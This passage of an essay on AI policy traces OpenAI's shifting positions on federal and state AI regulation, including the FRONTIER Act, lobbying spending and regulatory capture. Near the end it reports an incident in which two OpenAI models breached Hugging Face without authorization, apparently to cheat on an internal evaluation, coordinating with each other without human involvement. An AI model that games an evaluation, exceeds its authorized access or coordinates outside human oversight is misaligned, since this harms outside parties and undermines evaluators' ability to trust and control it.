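OpenAI was already asking for binding federal rules in June 2026, so it did not reverse its position on that question in September. The large change came between March 2025 and June 2026, when OpenAI went from proposing voluntary testing to proposing compulsory testing. That change was partly a return to an earlier position, since Altman had asked the Senate for something stricter in 2023.

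The headline fits the state bills better. If OpenAI lobbied against a bill and later endorsed it unchanged, it reversed its position. Its tone towards the states also changed. In July, Lehane warned them about policy creep, but in September he wrote that making state laws consistent "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

The Next Web objected instead that most of the requested rules described things a large laboratory already did, so a big company could meet them easily while a smaller rival would have to create a department. Lehane's exemption answers this for an ordinary start-up, but a new company trying to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would take on the full set of duties just as it became a competitive threat. However, its models would be as dangerous as OpenAI's, so it is hard to see why it should escape the tests.

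### What Congress did with the request

Congress had a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, almost as soon as OpenAI published its blueprint. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on 4 June that California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan had written it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explained that the 269-page draft would have suspended state laws on how companies build AI models. The suspension would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could have kept their rules on how people use AI.

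On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the suspension, which would have overruled them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their fear that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, was still arguing against the suspension in December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him telling a panel in Washington, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." In July, Lehane had called the draft a productive step forward and many of its provisions worthy of support.

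On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan moved the draft's safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that the duties grow with the size of the developer.

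On 15 September Lehane told legislators at a meeting in Washington that OpenAI supported the bill's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. It was the first time OpenAI had done so for a bill before Congress, but the company had asked for yearly audits in its own blueprint three months earlier. CBS also reported that OpenAI supported *parts* of the bill, which is not an endorsement of the whole bill.

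OpenAI was warmer about talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Semafor reported that it was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry regulate itself. OpenAI's support is awkward because the company had just declared voluntary commitments inadequate. Lehane had offered a defence in the September statement, writing that Congress shouldn't "let the perfect become the enemy of the good". It is hard to judge whether the talks would have produced anything good. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported two days later that the chance to act before the November elections had essentially gone.

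OpenAI signed up to another voluntary arrangement that month, an accord between President Trump and six technology companies. It relied largely on internal and external auditors. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) names Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) names Altman. Signing a voluntary accord is consistent with asking for compulsory rules, and Lehane had said that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it.

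However, Reuters reported in October that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending money on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said again that the donation was personal. Reuters also cited a *New York Times* report that the couple had backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

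On 4 November, the day after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, Lehane published an essay, "2028: The AI Election". Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* lists enforceable safety standards and ways to restrict or shut down dangerous systems among the essay's proposals. Lehane may have meant that the government could order a shutdown, which would go well beyond the June blueprint, or that companies should be able to switch off their own models, which SB 1047 would have required in 2024.

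Trahan then started rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Its original Section 9(b) barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November she published an outline that would instead set minimum federal protections and let states keep laws that protect people more.

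If the federal law gave Heron's maker 15 days to report an incident and a new California law gave it three, the California deadline would have no effect under the original clause. Trahan's floor would require the company to report within three days. Some state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one, such as a law that demanded faster reports of fewer kinds of incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether such a law was more protective.

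The floor conflicts with OpenAI's June request for "a single national framework" and the certainty that goes with it. It also makes the FRONTIER Act a good test of Lehane's promise in September to support bills that materially raise the safety bar, even if OpenAI would have designed them differently. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan's version would raise the bar by adding disclosure and audits on recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.

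On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state rules. In its guide *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected both parties to look for opportunities to legislate on frontier safety in 2027, but warned that a Democratic Congress and a Republican president made the timing uncertain.

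### Oversight before release

OpenAI's 2026 proposals include the compulsory oversight of development that Altman wanted in 2015 and that the company left out of its 2025 submission, but not the licence he asked for in 2023.

In some ways, the blueprint would let outsiders see more than the demonstrations Altman suggested in 2015. Assessors would also examine a company's security, its internal monitoring and the powerful models its own staff use. Developers would have to give CAISI measurements of their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

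The controls OpenAI has asked for are weaker than those Altman proposed in 2015. It has not asked Congress to require airgapped computers, though it now isolates its own frontier research more strictly as a voluntary precaution. Altman also proposed a human check on each round of self-improvement. Lehane wants governments to "preserve meaningful human control", which could mean the same thing or something much looser.

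Suppose Heron has begun to write the training code for its successor. The safeguard Altman suggested in 2015 would stop the work until a person intervened, whereas OpenAI's blueprint would let it continue while an assessor measured how much of the work Heron was doing and sent the results to CAISI.

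## What explains the changes in position?

Altman asked for compulsory federal licences in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership, and in 2026 it asked for compulsory tests that officials could not use to block a release. New evidence about what AI can do explains much of the shift towards stricter rules in 2026, but OpenAI's commercial interest better explains the limits of its requests.

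Three other explanations are worth testing. OpenAI may want strict rules for future systems but not for present products. It may prefer federal law to state law, or it may adapt its positions to whoever is in the White House. Each explanation fits some episodes, so the most useful episodes for testing them are those where they predict different positions.

| Episode | Different systems | Federal over state rules | Commercial interest | Adapting to the administration | New evidence |
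|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman asks for federal licences, May 2023 | Fits | Fits | Only if licences keep rivals out | Fits | Fits |
| OpenAI proposes a voluntary partnership, March 2025 | Doesn't fit | Partly | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| OpenAI backs a state bill limiting liability, April 2026 | Doesn't fit | Partly | Fits | No clear prediction | Doesn't fit |
| OpenAI asks for compulsory federal tests, June 2026 | Fits | Fits | Partly | Doesn't fit | Fits |
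| OpenAI endorses four California bills, September 2026 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Partly | Doesn't fit | Fits |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A poor fit shows only that an explanation can't account for the episode alone.

### Future systems and present products

If OpenAI wanted strict rules only for superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) and its close predecessors, it would resist regulation of ordinary products but accept stricter rules as its models became more powerful. Its early conduct fits this pattern, since it lobbied the EU over GPT-3 and Altman mostly wanted GPT-4 to be exempt from the licensing he proposed.

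The explanation is harder to sustain once the powerful models arrive. Altman told Senator Hirono in 2023 that licensing was for the approach to AGI. In September 2026, according to NDTV, Brockman described the release of OpenAI's model Astra as the beginning of the AGI era. If the explanation were right, Altman should have been asking for licences again by then. But *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported in June that he was urging lawmakers to reject approvals before release and to fund testing by the Commerce Department instead. Altman made this request himself, so the reversal is his as well as the company's.

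In June 2023 Altman wanted licences for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe, not just for SMI. A defender could say that Astra is still not SMI, but it fits his 2023 description well, since OpenAI paused some of its own work on the model over its hacking abilities.

The endorsement of California's SB 1119 fits this explanation badly for another reason. The bill requires independent audits of companion chatbots, which teenagers already use, whereas in 2023 Altman and his co-founders had called audits of weaker systems burdensome.

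### A preference for federal rules

A company that consistently preferred federal rules would accept strict duties from Congress and oppose frontier safety laws from any state. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 fits this pattern, and so does its letter to Governor Newsom a year later. In the later letter, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine winning the Space Race while state-by-state rules held back work on the transistor.

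By September 2026, though, OpenAI was supporting frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, and the four new California bills. Lehane wrote that the California bills were "not a substitute for federal regulation" but would help build momentum for it. In May, Bordelon (2026) had described a similar approach as a backup in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane was persuading Democratic-leaning states to pass laws that advanced his national plan.

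This weaker version of the explanation, in which OpenAI uses the states to get a national standard, accounts for its support of state laws that copy one another. It explains OpenAI's position on SB 813 less well, because OpenAI prefers independent assessments at the federal level.

A more basic problem is that OpenAI's steady preference for federal rules can't explain why its position changed. It kept changing what it wanted those rules to contain, and its 2025 plan proposed no federal safety duties. It consistently wanted to avoid dealing with many sets of rules, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to want that.

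### Commercial interest

People who explain OpenAI's positions by its commercial interest often mean one of two things. OpenAI might want rules to cost it as little as possible, or it might welcome expensive rules because they create a "moat" that protects it from smaller competitors. These motives predict opposite behaviour, so anyone who switches freely between them can explain whatever OpenAI does.

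The charge that regulation would protect OpenAI from smaller competitors came up in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor their models during training and evaluation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the charge to Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control systems company. Kimura argued that smaller developers would have to pay for more staff, technology and review committees, which would slow them down. OpenAI had made a similar argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom.

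The charge that OpenAI's positions serve to keep out competitors is weaker than it sounds. SB 53 requires only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. If California gave the monitoring duty the same threshold, most start-ups would be exempt. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which a company trying to keep out competitors should have liked because it would have made joining the leading developers more expensive.

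A simpler explanation, that OpenAI wanted to keep its costs down, fits more of the record, including the voluntary plan of 2025 and the refusal in 2026 to let officials block a release. It also fits OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm, which the other explanations don't account for well. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill and warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The bill would have become inactive if Congress passed an overlapping law, so it suited a company that wanted federal rules. But a company worried about catastrophes would have little reason to seek less liability for causing them. Within two months, OpenAI opposed "blanket safe harbors" in its June blueprint.

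Compulsory tests and monitoring are harder to explain this way, because they cost money. But OpenAI had already started to pay. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes its statement that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that already bears such costs gains from a law that makes its largest rivals bear them too, whether or not the law affects start-ups.

OpenAI also has products and shares to sell. In September Lehane called strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors may well prefer predictable rules to another scandal, though OpenAI has not given that as its reason for changing position.

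The four bills that OpenAI endorsed in September 2026 burden the company less than they might seem to. Three of them deal with assessors, auditors and DNA makers. Only SB 1119 directly regulates a kind of product that OpenAI might sell, and Lehane said it built on protections for young people that the company was already promoting.

Like the two former employees who supported SB 1047, Jan Leike criticized OpenAI's priorities. Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling superintelligent AI, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He was talking about work inside the company, not its lobbying.

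Goldman reported that half the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by summer 2024. By May 2025, nearly a fifth of the company worked in sales. OpenAI may therefore have had fewer people arguing for strict rules when it wrote the voluntary plan. But the departures can't explain why OpenAI asked for more regulation a year later.

### What OpenAI spends on lobbying

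US law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI first hired federal lobbyists in November 2023, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis of these filings by a campaign group. OpenAI's own reports give these totals:

| Period | Reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| October to December 2023 | $0.26 million |
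| 2024 | $1.76 million |
| 2025 | $2.99 million |
| January to September 2026 | $3.75 million |

Issue One gives the 2025 figure, and Ithildin, a website that compiles the filings, lists the quarterly amounts that make up the earlier figures. Ithildin's total for 2023 to 2025 is higher, at about $6.95 million, because it adds the filings of three outside firms. That probably counts some money twice, since a company's own report should include what it pays such firms.

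OpenAI spent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that it spent $1.53 million in the third quarter, a record for the company but less than Anthropic's $2.11 million. OpenAI still spends modestly compared with big technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, almost nine times as much as OpenAI.

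OpenAI's lobbying filings do not show which side it took on the subjects they list. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in spending, four lobbyists, and subjects such as "Artificial intelligence, copyright". By the third quarter of 2026, Infobae reports, the subjects included cybersecurity tests for advanced models, safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. A company could lobby on any of these subjects to strengthen a bill or to weaken it.

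Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, though it also quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Reuters reports that Anthropic has given at least $40 million to a political group that opposes overriding state laws. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in the same quarter that it set its record for quarterly lobbying spending.

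Besides the $25 million for Leading the Future, Brockman personally gave $25 million to President Trump's political fund in the second half of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Each gift was more than eight times what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying that year.

### Regulatory capture

Critics who accuse OpenAI of shaping rules for its own benefit often call this regulatory capture. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating language models, defines capture as a regulator advancing the interests of the industry it is supposed to regulate, or of special interests, instead of the public interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a much broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. That could include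 successful lobbying by a safety charity. The narrower definition is more useful here because it requires the regulator to put industry or special interests ahead of the public interest.

*RegNLP* gives OpenAI's White Paper on the EU AI Act as an example of regulatory capture. The White Paper was at most an attempt at capture, because asking for weaker rules doesn't in itself capture a regulator, and the EU granted only some of OpenAI's requests.

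AI seems vulnerable to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the process of capture "need not be a corrupt one".

Suppose the government's testing centre, CAISI, has too few experts to examine the imaginary model Heron. It borrows test methods from Heron's maker, hires some of the company's former staff, and asks the company to explain odd results. Even if everyone involved is honest, CAISI will mostly look for dangers the company has already thought of. Other industries could also capture a central AI regulator. The *Framework* lists lawyers, health care and education among the groups whose interests AI threatens, and such groups might want stricter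 rules than the public needs.

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. In 15 of the interviews, experts said companies gained influence by setting the agenda, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. OpenAI's 2025 plan matches those fears more closely than the charge that it sought regulation to keep out competitors. The interviews record expert opinion and don't measure how often capture happens.

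*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a vice-president of AI research at Meta. This is firmer evidence than an interview, but it can't show that the affiliations changed what the authors recommended.

Lobbying on AI has grown. *Generative Influence*, by the campaign group Public Citizen, counts 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, based on disclosures to the House of Representatives. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020.

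A rule that benefits a company may also benefit the public. Kimura, who made the moat argument, also thought monitoring might be necessary because AI was becoming so advanced. "Both of those statements can exist at the same time," he said. For example, AB 1864 requires DNA makers to screen orders, which helps OpenAI because another industry guards against misuse of OpenAI's models. The screening also protects people who might catch an engineered virus.

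A better test is therefore whether a rule reduces a serious danger, and whether a version that gave the company less of an advantage would work as well. Monitoring during development does fairly well on this test, because legislators can exempt small developers and still cover the largest laboratories. Leaving officials without power to stop a release does worse, because although the public gets new models sooner, it has to rely on the developer's judgement when a model's test results are bad.

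### Adapting to whoever has power

Until late 2025, OpenAI largely asked for oversight under President Biden and for freedom under President Trump, as it would have if it adapted its views to each administration. Altman called for licensing while Biden was president, and OpenAI proposed the voluntary plan within two months of Trump's return.

In his May 2025 testimony, Altman said his position had changed because he had become more afraid of regulation going too far. He may well have meant it. The change of president could also have influenced him, as could competition from China, which had become a closer rival by then.

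Deference to the White House alone doesn't explain OpenAI's positions in 2026. thezvi noted that the June blueprint appeared right after an executive order that made testing nominally voluntary, but OpenAI wanted Congress to make it compulsory. In September OpenAI endorsed state bills, although Trump had ordered officials to challenge state AI laws. AP reports that he has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry" and encouraged it to police itself.

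OpenAI may instead have been adapting to the people it expected to hold power next. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported in early October that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Lau and colleagues reported that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

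This version fits the 2026 changes much better, but it is hard to test, because almost any request for regulation could be an attempt to please voters. The new Congress should provide a better test. If OpenAI accepts Lori Trahan's plan to let states keep stricter safety laws, it will have given up the single national standard it has sought since 2024. Political adaptation will then be a good explanation, unless another serious incident has happened first.

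### New evidence of capability and danger

OpenAI attributes its 2026 positions to AI becoming more capable. In June, it said it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in existing systems. It expected this to increase competition between companies and countries, and to create problems that existing institutions were not ready for. In September, Lehane also cited growing capabilities as the reason for endorsing state bills that OpenAI had not backed before.

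The Hugging Face breach in July came between those two statements. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, two OpenAI models exploited a security weakness to get in, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. Infobae reports that OpenAI called the breach the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization.

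PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026) reports that Altman met lawmakers on 29 July and told reporters he supported federal AI legislation. He was already lobbying for federal testing in June, so his support can't have begun with the breach.

The breach had a clearer effect on the details. OpenAI's June proposal on incident reports had largely left out internal tests, but the monitoring and notification rules the company requested in August and September cover them. A general wish to please voters does not explain such a specific change well.

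It is less clear whether OpenAI was learning or limiting the damage to its reputation. State legislators were adding to the pressure. Six days before OpenAI's September statement, the lead sponsors of three state laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). A company worried only about its image might have made the same requests, but OpenAI also paused some internal work on Astra and accepted delays to its research, which suggests it took the danger seriously.

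The 2025 plan is the main evidence against this explanation. Models were much stronger than in 2023, and Altman expected AGI before January 2029, but OpenAI asked for less regulation. It could have decided that GPT-4 had done less harm than people feared. However, neither Lehane in his submission nor Altman in his testimony argued this. They emphasized China and the burden of state laws.

OpenAI still has not named anyone outside the company who could order a test to stop. The breach does not explain this omission either, because when a company's models attack outsiders during a test, that is a good reason to give an outsider that power. OpenAI's commercial interest explains it better than the evidence does, since monitoring adds to a developer's costs, while an outside order to stop could delay its next product.
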